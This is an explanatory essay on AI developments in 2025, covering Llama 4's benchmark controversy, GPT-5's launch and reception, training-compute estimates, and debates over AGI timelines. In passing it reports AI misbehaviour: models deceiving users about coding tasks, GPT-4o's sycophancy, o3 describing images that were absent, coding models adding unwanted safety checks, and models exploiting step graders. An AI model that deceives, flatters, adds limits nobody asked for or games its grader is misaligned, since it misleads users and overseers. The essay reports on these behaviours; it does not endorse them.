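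LMArena tightened its rules in stages. Under its May 2025 policy, a company that had tested more than ten models at once would get only a provisional rating until 2,000 new votes arrived after release. By April 2026, a company that wanted a rating published shortly before release had to confirm in writing that it would release the identical model. The site, now called Arena, removes the rating if the two models differ. Companies may still test several variants privately.

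### Coding, long documents and bugs

The downloadable models had mixed test results. Maverick solved only 16% of Aider's coding exercises, about a third as many as GPT-4.5 or DeepSeek's V3. It did better on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines several tests, scoring 49 points, one fewer than GPT-4o and four fewer than the latest DeepSeek V3. Artificial Analysis also found no marked weakness in coding.

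Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives the model a score of 132 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is estimated from many benchmarks. That score matched DeepSeek-V3's and ranked 15th among the 101 models that Epoch AI tracked at the time. A Llama model from July 2024 scores 128, so Meta had made only a small improvement in nine months.

The results on long documents were much worse. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests whether models can follow a plot, including how events change over time and what each character knows. On stories of 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of questions correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Meta had advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens, but had trained it on inputs of no more than 256,000. Its evidence for the larger figure included a "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has to find one planted item in a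 long text. This is much easier than understanding a story, so Scout could do well on Meta's test and badly on Fiction.live's.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on early deployments. He wrote that Meta had released the models "as soon as they were ready" and that other companies would need several days to get them running properly. Some evidence supports this. When Willison asked Scout to summarise an online discussion, it repeated fragments of sentences until it reached its output limit, which looked like the result of a faulty installation. Artificial Analysis also found a problem in its own marking, which had rejected answers phrased as "The best answer is A". Correcting it raised Scout from 36 to 43 points, but Maverick only from 49 to 50. Faulty installations are a less convincing explanation for Maverick's 35th place more than three weeks after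 release.

An anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum, supposedly by a Meta researcher, made the more serious allegation that managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into post-training. A model trained that way could score well by remembering answers. Al-Dahle also denied this allegation, writing that it was "simply not true and we would never do that". VentureBeat described the post as unverified, and many readers doubted that it was genuine.

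In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". His remark suggests that Meta did this for more than the LMArena rating, but it does not confirm the charge that Meta trained on test questions. LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving to start his own company and openly criticised Meta's new AI leadership, but his account fits what Zuckerberg had already admitted about LMArena.

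### Behemoth and the reorganisation

Zuckerberg told Patel that Behemoth would be Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier". Two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported in *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025) that Meta had postponed it. Meta had moved the release from April to June, and then to autumn or later. Its engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and some staff doubted that it was enough of an advance to release. Senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team.

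Meta never released Behemoth. Lockwood attributes the cancellation to poor performance.

Meta then changed who ran its AI work. It invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to co-lead a new superintelligence lab, as Windows Central reported. LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, now reported to Wang, according to Fortune (2025). LeCun later said that Zuckerberg had "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" in Llama 4 and had sidelined the whole generative AI group. By August 2026, Meta's *Llama 4* page listed a newer model family, Muse, above Llama.

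### One company or the whole field?

With Llama 4, Meta advertised a rating from a model it did not release, claimed an input length far beyond anything it had trained on, and failed to finish its largest model. Mowshowitz called Scout and Maverick "deeply disappointing" and mainly concluded that people should trust Meta less.

Others drew conclusions about AI in general. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv of New York University told the Journal that "the progress is quite small across all the labs, all the models". In *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, Nusca (2025) wrote that engineers were reaching "the upper limit of what's possible using the current approach". In *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*, Crouse (2025) linked the delay to questions about whether large models had plateaued. LeCun considers language models a "dead end" for superintelligence, but he held similar views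 long before Llama 4.

Meta's rivals had similar trouble. GPT-5 was late, and Anthropic had still not released Claude 3.5 Opus. This similarity is the best argument that very large models were hard to turn into worthwhile products in early 2025, as GPT-4.5 had already suggested.

Behemoth adds little to that case because it was a small increase in scale. Training compute is roughly proportional to the parameters used per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Behemoth used 288 billion parameters per token, while the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, used all 405 billion of its parameters. Meta had also slightly more than doubled the training data. On that basis, Behemoth took only about one and a half times as much compute as the earlier model, so its failure is weak evidence about what a tenfold increase would achieve.

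Llama 4 also disappointed partly because its competitors were improving. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model released weeks earlier, led LMArena when Llama 4 came out and scored more than three times as high as Maverick on Fiction.live's longest stories. The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had turned to models that combine ordinary answers with reasoning, and were making clear progress with them. Meta had no reasoning model to release, though Zuckerberg told Patel that one would come out "at some point".

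## GPT-5: how it was built, launched and received

GPT-5 was delayed, and OpenAI released other models in the meantime. In February 2025 Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap and outlined what GPT-5 would add. In April he postponed GPT-5 again and released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford repeated a rumour that OpenAI had considered calling each of GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 "GPT-5", but that all three had fallen short.

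Altman raised expectations anyway. On a comedian's podcast in July, he said GPT-5 had perfectly answered a question he didn't understand himself, and that he "felt useless relative to the AI" (Business Today's *Sam Altman says AI might one day solve questions*, 2025). Windows Central's *Sam Altman is afraid of OpenAI's GPT-5 creation* reports that he also compared the work to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and spoke of scientists who look at their creation and ask "What have we done?" The day before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station in *Star Wars*, with no text.

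He told journalists that day that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student, according to Arise News' *Altman unveils GPT-5, calling it pretty much unimaginable in human history*. GPT-5 felt like "a PhD-level expert in any topic", in the wording Fortune (2025) quoted. The comparison suggested a jump as large as the previous ones. He also called GPT-5 a "significant step along the path to A.G.I.", according to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025).

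### Two models and a router

On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5, a system of several models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions, a slower reasoning model called GPT-5 thinking, and a router that chooses between them for each message in ChatGPT. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* likened the fast model to an improved GPT-4o and the reasoning model to o3.

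The router chose a model based on the type of conversation, how hard the request looked, whether the request needed tools such as web search, and any explicit instruction. A request for a birthday message would normally go to the fast model, while adding "think hard about this" would send a question to the reasoning model. OpenAI kept training the router on data such as when users switched models manually and which answers they preferred. Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version took over. OpenAI planned to eventually merge everything into a single model.

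The router replaced a menu of models that Altman called a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). To get the best answer, users had to know that o3 was better than GPT-4o at mathematics, and that "4o" and "o4-mini" were different models. With GPT-5, they would only have to type a question. Free users also got access, with tighter limits than subscribers. Pro subscribers got unlimited use and GPT-5 pro, a version that reasoned for longer. On launch day, OpenAI also began removing GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT.

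Developers got the reasoning model directly, without the router, and could set how much it reasoned. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a sixtieth and a fifteenth of GPT-4.5's prices. Two smaller versions, mini and nano, were cheaper. Willison's summary of 324 comments, which cost just over $2.10 with GPT-4.5, would have cost about 4.5 cents with GPT-5, plus the cost of any reasoning.

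### OpenAI's launch scores

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, which it had released less than four months earlier, and with GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. GPT-5 and o3 both ran at their "high" reasoning setting.

| Test | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 94.6% | 88.9% | 46.4% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics, with a coding tool) | 26.3% | 15.8% | not given |
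| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 85.7% | 83.3% | 66.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 74.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% |
| Aider (programming exercises) | 88.0% | 79.6% | 52.9% |
| τ²-bench telecom (customer service) | 96.7% | 58.2% | 34.0% |
| τ²-bench airline (customer service) | 62.6% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
| FActScore (false claims; lower is better) | 2.8% | 23.5% | 6.7% |

GPT-5 beat o3 on nearly every benchmark, usually by a few points. Some of these small gaps understate the improvement. On AIME, for example, scores were already near the maximum, but GPT-5 got about half as many problems wrong as o3.

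People who remembered the December 2024 preview of o3 had a reason to be unimpressed, though. OpenAI had reported 25.2% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-Bench for that version, and GPT-5's scores eight months later were only slightly higher, although the conditions were not identical. The o3 that OpenAI released in April was a different and weaker model, and GPT-5's FrontierMath score was two-thirds higher than that model's.

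OpenAI left 23 of the 500 problems out of GPT-5's SWE-Bench score because they did not run reliably on its computers. If GPT-5 had failed all 23, its score would have been about 71.5%. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had just released, scored 74.5%, so OpenAI's lead of 0.4 points was too small to mean much. Wildeford noted that GPT-5 scored below Claude when Epoch AI ran the test independently.

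OpenAI emphasized factual accuracy. It found that, on requests resembling real ChatGPT traffic and with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. When GPT-5 used reasoning, its answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain one.

The comparison with o3 makes GPT-5 look better because o3 made things up unusually often. In OpenAI's results for developers, which come from tests without web search, 23.5% of o3's claims on FActScore were false, against 6.7% for the older and simpler GPT-4.1. On two other factual tests, GPT-4.1 had error rates of 0.7% and 1.1%, slightly lower than GPT-5's 1.0% and 1.2%. Much of GPT-5's improvement therefore came from fixing a fault that reasoning models had introduced.

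GPT-5 was also better at admitting when it couldn't do something. OpenAI tested this by removing the images from a set of questions about scientific charts. Its o3 model confidently described the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

GPT-5 still hallucinated often on harder questions. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding over several rounds of conversation. GPT-5's reasoning model had an average hallucination rate of 64.8%, close to the 65.6% of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate for the later GPT-5.2 reasoning model was 53.8%, or 38.2% with web search. The test was designed to be hard, so these figures don't contradict OpenAI's, but they show how much the error rate depends on what people ask.

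In OpenAI's internal test of professional work in over 40 occupations, including law, logistics and engineering, GPT-5 with reasoning did as well as experts or better in roughly half the cases. That was a strong result for a program costing a few cents a question, but it fell well short of Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "PhD-level expert in any topic".

### Where rivals led

GPT-5's clearest loss was on ARC-AGI-2, where it solved 9.9% of the puzzles and xAI's Grok 4 solved about 16%. The benchmark is a harder successor to the visual puzzles that o3 had become known for solving. ARC Prize had members of the public try the new puzzles, with at most ten people per puzzle, and kept only those that at least two people solved (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

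The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* also reported that GPT-5 cost $0.73 per puzzle attempted and Grok 4 between $2 and $4. Although GPT-5 solved fewer puzzles, dividing these costs by the success rates makes it cheaper per solved puzzle, at about $7 compared with $12 to $25 for Grok 4.

On the original ARC-AGI puzzles, GPT-5 scored 65.7%, slightly behind Grok 4 and well behind the o3 preview's 75.7%. OpenAI had celebrated ARC-AGI in December but did not mention it in the GPT-5 presentation. Much of the progress between December and August was in price. The o3 preview had cost about $17 per puzzle in its cheaper configuration, while GPT-5 cost $0.51.

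GPT-5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's combined index, ahead of Grok 4 and o3, and narrowly first on LMArena, ahead of Gemini. OpenAI had the best general-purpose model by a small margin, though other companies led on particular tests. These results would have been respectable for an ordinary release, but people had waited more than two years for GPT-5.

### Complaints about the product

The trouble began during the launch presentation, which included two faulty charts. The first, of SWE-Bench scores, made GPT-5 look better than it should have. It gave o3's 69.1% a bar of the same height as GPT-4o's 30.8%. GPT-5's score without reasoning, 52.8%, had a taller bar than o3's, as FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out. The second chart, on how often models deceived users about coding tasks, had a bar of the right height for GPT-5 but labelled it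 50.0% instead of 16.5%, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*. Altman called it a "mega chart screwup", and OpenAI corrected the charts on its website. The mistakes were embarrassing, especially in a chart about deception, but they have no bearing on how good the model was.

The faulty router mattered more. In an 8 August post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman said that the router had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. In the uncorrected SWE-Bench figures, GPT-5 solved 74.9% of the problems with reasoning and 52.8% without it, while o3 solved 69.1%. Someone who had been choosing o3 for coding might now have had their questions sent to GPT-5 without reasoning. For that user, ChatGPT would have become worse even though OpenAI's best model had not.

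Even a working router could make bad choices. Altman said OpenAI was also adjusting when the router switched to reasoning. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, told Goldman that making a router really work was "very nontrivial" and could be as hard as building Amazon's recommendation system. He suspected, but could not confirm, that parts of one request sometimes went to different models, which produced contradictions.

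Users had another reason for distrust, because OpenAI pays less when the router picks the cheaper model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that people had little reason to let a company make that choice for them, and recommended that OpenAI at least show which model had answered. OpenAI agreed to do so.

MacRumors (2025) reported that subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan complained that they hit their usage limits too quickly and that replies were too short. OpenAI promised to double the Plus limits. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reported that by 13 August OpenAI had set a limit of 3,000 messages a week for the reasoning model and let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". This menu partly reversed the simplification that GPT-5 was supposed to bring.

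The loudest complaint was about losing GPT-4o. Many people had built their work around it, and some were emotionally attached to it. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one Reddit user called the change a bait-and-switch and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI had given no warning. Anthropic had given two months' notice before shutting off three Claude 3 models, and about 200 people still held a mock funeral for them in San Francisco.

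OpenAI had intended some of the changes these users disliked. Earlier in the year, an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter less. In OpenAI's tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. The company acknowledged at launch that such changes can make users less satisfied. Both the users who missed GPT-4o's warmth and those who wanted fewer empty compliments were judging this change rather than the model's intelligence.

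OpenAI relented within a day and let Plus subscribers go back to GPT-4o. It restored more of the old models the following week, and also released an update to make GPT-5 warmer.

### Complaints about capability

Other critics thought GPT-5 was not much of an advance. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, told Goldman that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had been a massive jump, while "four to five was not noticeably better".

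Users also shared mistakes online. Futurism's *Off the Charts* reported that they were quick to find errors in images and diagrams. Such examples can show that a model makes a certain kind of mistake but not how often, because people share the funniest failures. On launch day it was also hard to know which model had made a given mistake.

Specialists' reports are more informative. According to Wildeford, Daniel Litt, a mathematician who tests models, found no noticeable improvement for mathematical work, and Jesse Richardson, an election forecaster, did not find GPT-5 good at forecasting. Wildeford also found that GPT-5 wrote worse when it reasoned for longer. But Platformer's reporter thought it "clearly superior" to OpenAI's earlier models at coding and creative writing. These are a few people's impressions from the first days, but they are broadly consistent with the benchmarks. GPT-5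 was somewhat better than o3, by an amount that depended on the task.

As with GPT-4.5, intermediate models had already given regular users most of the improvement since GPT-4. Wildeford thought OpenAI should have used the name GPT-5 for o1, which had introduced a new way of improving models and was the closest thing to another jump like GPT-3 or GPT-4.

### What Altman conceded and what the usage data showed

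At a dinner with reporters a week after the launch, Altman said, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (quoted in OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*). He had already written that suddenly removing models people relied on was a mistake. But he told the reporters that only "a very small percentage" of users had intense relationships with a model, and that he had felt "not an ounce" of grief for GPT-4o himself (Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*). His concessions were all about how OpenAI had introduced GPT-5, and he did not say that the model was weaker than he had promised.

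He also reported that developers' traffic had doubled in 48 hours, that ChatGPT was setting new records for daily users, and that OpenAI was "out of GPUs". This growth shows that the backlash didn't drive many people away. It is weaker evidence of the model's quality, because many people would try a famous new model at a low price however good it was.

Before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day, Altman wrote in a post that Willison (2025) quoted. That share rose to 7% within days of the launch, and among Plus subscribers it rose from 7% to 24%. Some of the increase came from the router switching people to reasoning automatically, so it doesn't show that all the new users chose to try a reasoning model.

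Fast Company's *You’re using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) used these numbers to explain the gap between OpenAI's hopes and the public's reaction. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, and Wildeford estimated that 98% of them paid nothing. Nearly all of these people were moving from GPT-4o, and the improvement in mathematics or coding was enormous for anyone who got the reasoning model. Critics who wrote about AI professionally had mostly been using o3 since April and saw a much smaller change.

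I think the timing of the fault also mattered, because the router failed on the day newcomers might have noticed the difference.

### Less training compute than GPT-4.5

In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. No earlier GPT had used less than its predecessor. The explanation is that post-training had become a way to improve a model with relatively little compute.

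In Epoch AI's example, a company spends $200 million on pre-training a model and $2 million on post-training. With the methods that produced reasoning models, it could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

That only matches the older model, but the company can beat it by spending some of the savings on more post-training. Epoch AI estimated that tripling post-training compute was now at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. For the original $202 million model, tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million, and tripling post-training another $4 million. Raising the $22 million model's post-training tenfold, to $20 million, would bring the cost of the whole run to $40 million, a fifth of the original.

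These gains could not stay cheap for long. One estimate cited by Epoch AI had post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending of $2 million on post-training would rise to $20 million after four months and $200 million after eight. That would equal the cost of the large model's pre-training, and tripling post-training again would add $400 million. Epoch AI therefore expected the rapid growth to end within little more than a year, and thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

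OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself partly because experiments on a large model are expensive and it faced pressure from competitors. It may also have had too few good problems to train on, since these take time to design. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

The cost of running a large model may have been another reason, but Epoch AI was unsure how much it mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a smaller, cheaper one.

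OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so all of this is inferred from outside. The $200 million in the example is a round number. Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million and guessed that GPT-4.5 had cost slightly less. The tenfold reduction in pre-training compute is a rough estimate from limited data. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training material for GPT-5, some of that model's compute should arguably also count towards GPT-5's total.

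Wildeford reached a similar conclusion from GPT-5's speed, guessing that OpenAI had built it on something like GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. GPT-5's low price also fits this, though a company can set a low price to win customers. Epoch AI's finding seems fairly reliable about the direction of the difference, but the size is much less certain.

GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final training run was smaller. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, was growing from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

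### What a modest GPT-5 could show about scaling

GPT-5 was not the much larger model its name suggested, so it did not prove, as some people thought, that making models larger had stopped improving them. Under OpenAI's earlier naming pattern, GPT-5 would have had a hundred times GPT-4's training compute, which no model yet had. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times as much as GPT-4. Wildeford calculated that OpenAI would not have the chips for a model with ten times GPT-4.5's compute until the end of 2025, when it was due to complete the first phase of Stargate, its data-centre project.

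In reply, critics reasonably asked why OpenAI had not built something larger. Aiden Chaoyang He, a co-founder of the AI company TensorOpera, wrote that even OpenAI "lacks the ability to train a super-large model" and had resorted to a router instead. Taken literally, this is wrong, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5, a very large model. But it had not managed to turn a model of that size into a product that people preferred at a price they would pay. Epoch AI's explanation was that experiments were slow and training problems were in short supply. These are real obstacles, but Epoch AI treats them as temporary, and GPT-5 provided no evidence for or against that view.

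Wildeford had hoped that GPT-5 would be a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5, which would have provided the missing test of whether a larger base model helped. It apparently wasn't. Wildeford thought OpenAI might have wanted speed, or might have found that the larger base didn't help. The second explanation would be a strong sign that pre-training no longer gave sufficient returns, but people outside the company couldn't tell which was right.

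GPT-5 counts against the most optimistic forecasts from January. After the o3 preview, some people thought reinforcement learning might scale quickly enough for AI to improve at enormous speed during 2025. Wildeford argued that GPT-5 would have been a leap if they were right, and that its ordinary gains weighed "strongly against" the idea. This seems right, though o3 had been on sale for less than four months and OpenAI took part of the improvement as efficiency. In OpenAI's measurements, GPT-5 did better than o3 while using 50% to 80% fewer output tokens. Falling short of the January forecasts does not imply a slowdown, and GPT-5's time horizon was close to what Wildeford had predicted from the existing trend.

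GPT-5's best results were in mathematics, coding and the use of software tools, where answers are easy to check. Much of January's optimism rested on the hope that skill at such problems would carry over to other work, but it was still unclear whether it would. Benchmarks also favour tasks with checkable answers, so they can make a model look more broadly capable than it is. OpenAI's test of professional work in 40 occupations came closer to measuring performance on other work, but in August 2025 it was still internal, so nobody outside the company could check it.

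## The argument that AGI was further off, June to October 2025

Some of the best-known arguments that AGI was further off had little to do with GPT-5. One appeared two months before its release, and several came from people who used the latest models every day and were impressed by them. GPT-5 brought these arguments a much larger audience, and as they spread, people treated three different claims as one.

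The argument that AGI was further off took three forms: that AI had stopped improving, that it was improving steadily but by less than company leaders had promised, or that it was improving quickly but lacked some ability that AGI requires. A single strong new model would refute the first claim but might not affect the third.

### Models that do not learn on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in June that the missing ability was continual learning, or picking up new skills and knowledge while working. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for his podcast, asking models to tidy transcripts, pick clips worth posting and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, even though short tasks with text as both input and output ought to suit a language model.

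Patel was bothered more that the models never got better. His human editors had noticed many small things about his audience and improved over months. A model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so a user can only rewrite the instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has to play Charlie Parker from those alone.

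He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and less because of their raw intelligence. Models can't build up context or learn in this way, and he saw no obvious way to give them the ability. AI could therefore do many separate tasks tolerably well and still be unable to do a whole job. If AI progress stopped completely, he expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even then companies would automate white-collar work within five years, because data on it is easy to collect.

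Models do learn something within a session. After Patel had rewritten several paragraphs of an essay himself, a model began making good suggestions for the next one, but the improvement vanished when the session ended. In an interview with Patel that October, Andrej Karpathy gave a calculation that helps explain why. Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves room for only about 0.07 bits of stored information per token. While the model reads a conversation, it keeps a temporary record of about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy likened what a model retains from training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the temporary record to working memory. He thought that people move material from working memory into longer-term memory during sleep, and that language models have no equivalent step.

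Companies were already trying to work around this. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, periodically condenses a long session into a written summary. Patel found that the tool would then undo improvements they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reasons for them.

He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 it would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. He didn't expect AI to do the taxes sooner because a model might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and because there was no huge public collection of data on people using computers for it to learn from.

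Even so, Patel described a tool that could build a working application from a vague description as a "baby general intelligence". He also expected AI to improve suddenly once models could learn on the job, since copies working in every occupation could pool what they learned. But he thought the rapid growth in training compute could not continue past 2030, after which the chance of AGI in any given year would fall sharply.

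Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also thought there was about an even chance of drastic change by 2032. But in a reply to Patel, he rejected the idea that reinforcement learning differs in kind from human learning. He argued that people learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that an AI could do the same. Models were worse at judging their own work and needed many more examples, but he thought these were differences of degree, and both were shrinking. He also thought that problems other than a lack of on-the-job learning usually held models back. In software engineering, they could not yet match a person given three hours, mostly because they got confused or planned badly. Three hours is too short for a lack of months of accumulated experience to be the main problem.

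Kokotajlo, the AI 2027 co-author, mostly agreed with Patel about the taxes. He disagreed about continual learning, which he thought was as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2028. He argued that once AI could replace the best programmers, it would speed up AI research so much that an invention that had seemed due in 2032 would arrive within the year. This argument assumes that AI can accelerate research before it can learn on the job. Patel's premise gives some reason to doubt that, because researchers also build up context over months.

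Steve Newman, a software engineer, developed the objection in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*. He connected continual learning with sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars had logged millions of hours and the company was still preparing them for motorways and snow. Reinforcement learning makes this worse on long tasks, because each attempt yields only roughly one bit of information, whether the result was right or wrong. In a month, a model working at human speed could attempt about 10,000 one-minute tasks but only one month-long project, so it would get a ten-thousandth as much feedback from the project.

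Newman also doubted that copies could easily pool their learning. Training an accounting model and a therapy model would change their parameters in different directions, and combining them might not produce a model that is good at both. Pooling could also be a problem because the accounting model would have learned its clients' secrets.

Altman seemed to accept part of the objection. At the GPT-5 press briefing, he said that AGI would come when AI could learn continuously, a condition Newman had never heard him mention. Newman had drafted his essay before the launch. In response to GPT-5, he added one point, about its router, and left the others unchanged.

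### Karpathy's decade of agents

Greg Brockman of OpenAI had called 2025 the year of agents. Karpathy said in his October interview with Patel that this would be the decade of agents. He used "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern whom a manager could trust with the work. He used the existing agents daily and called them "extremely impressive", but he thought they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer well and had no continual learning. He expected these problems to take about ten years to fix.

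Karpathy's most concrete evidence came from nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that builds a small ChatGPT-like system from scratch. He had written his own method for synchronizing eight chips during training. The coding models kept trying to replace it with the standard method, apparently because that method was so common in their training data. They also added safety checks he didn't want and used out-of-date commands. He found them useful for routine code and for a programming language he knew less well, but of little help with the unusual parts. He called the results "slop" and complained that the industry was pretending they were amazing.

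This bears on Kokotajlo's reply to Patel, because AI would have to write code that nobody has written before to speed up AI research. Karpathy said AI's weakness at writing such code was part of why his timelines were longer. However, this was one expert's experience with one small project, and he also said that GPT-5 Pro was surprisingly good compared with what had existed a year earlier.

Karpathy was equally critical of reinforcement learning, the method behind much of January's optimism. Training strengthens every step of an attempt that reaches the right answer, including any wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would instead review the solution and work out which parts had helped. Researchers were trying to get models to grade individual steps, but a model trained for long against such a grader tends to find nonsense that the grader scores highly.

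He admitted that the figure of ten years was largely intuition, based on some 15 years of watching predictions in the field. He also drew on a small experiment from some years earlier, in which he rebuilt a 1989 neural network for reading handwritten digits and updated it with 33 years of better algorithms. This halved its errors, but further gains also required more data and computation. He concluded that everything has to improve together, and expected AI to change about as much in the next decade as it had in the last.

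Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought this was the main mistake. He saw little reason to expect 2025 to 2035 to resemble 2015 to 2025, because investment had grown enormously and AI was already helping to build better AI. He also thought a large improvement in one ingredient could make up for a lack of progress in another. Ten years seemed to him "an eternity" to wait for useful agents, though he found the estimate less strange if Karpathy's standard for an agent amounted to AGI.

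The dispute is partly about definitions. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy*, noted that Karpathy used the word "agent" differently from him. The day before, Willison had accepted that 2025 was the year of agents after all. A program that uses tools in a loop to finish a coding task can be an agent in Willison's looser sense and still be far from a trustworthy intern.

In Fortune, Roytburg (2025) wrote that the interview had sent "shockwaves through the tech world" and called it a sobering assessment of progress towards AGI. Karpathy was milder in his own summary, saying the remaining problems were "tractable" but difficult. A decade is longer than Amodei's forecast but still well within most people's working lives.

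### Sutton's case against starting from language models

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, argued in Patel's September interview, *Richard Sutton*, that language models were the wrong place to start. He went further than Patel and Karpathy, who thought the models lacked something.

Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and argues that a system needs a goal before any action can be better or worse than another. A language model learns to produce what a person would say, but its training doesn't show whether saying it was a good idea or what happened as a result. Patel pointed out that a model does predict how a user might reply. Sutton answered that when the prediction fails, the model doesn't change itself to do better next time.

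He also drew on his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which he observed that methods relying on computation tend to overtake methods that build in human knowledge. People often cite the essay to support scaling language models. Sutton said that, besides computation, these models use a great deal of human knowledge in the form of text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, since experience doesn't run out as text does.

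Patel's best reply was that companies could combine pre-training, which gives a model enough knowledge to get some answers right, with reinforcement learning, which can then give it a goal. A language model trained this way had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of assumptions without observing the world. He accepted that starting from human knowledge need not do harm in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice because researchers became attached to that approach.

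They also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton said that infants learn by trying things, that imitation plays almost no part in animal learning, and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel cited Joseph Henrich's work on culture in reply, arguing that nobody could reason out how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders first. Sutton accepted this but considered it a small addition to trial and error.

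Karpathy made a different argument in reply to Sutton. A zebra can run within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. Evolution gave it that ability, and engineers can't rerun evolution. Karpathy called pre-training a "crappy" but practical substitute that produces something more like a ghost imitating people than an animal.

Sutton's criticism applies most clearly to a model that has only had pre-training. It is weaker against reasoning models, which get feedback on whether their answers are right, and the Olympiad result shows that this feedback can improve them a great deal. His remaining objection is that such feedback is hard to obtain outside mathematics and coding. The same doubt about untested kinds of work had applied to reasoning models since o1.

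### What Marcus meant by a wall

GPT-5 helped Marcus more than any other critic. In a post two days after the launch, he argued that the model's mistakes had a common cause, which he had been describing since the 1990s. Neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training examples and badly on those that differ too much, a difficulty known as distribution shift. In 1998 he had shown experimentally that the networks of the time could not reliably extend a rule beyond the examples they had seen. He also cited a new study from Arizona State University, which described written-out reasoning as "a brittle mirage" that disappears outside the training data.

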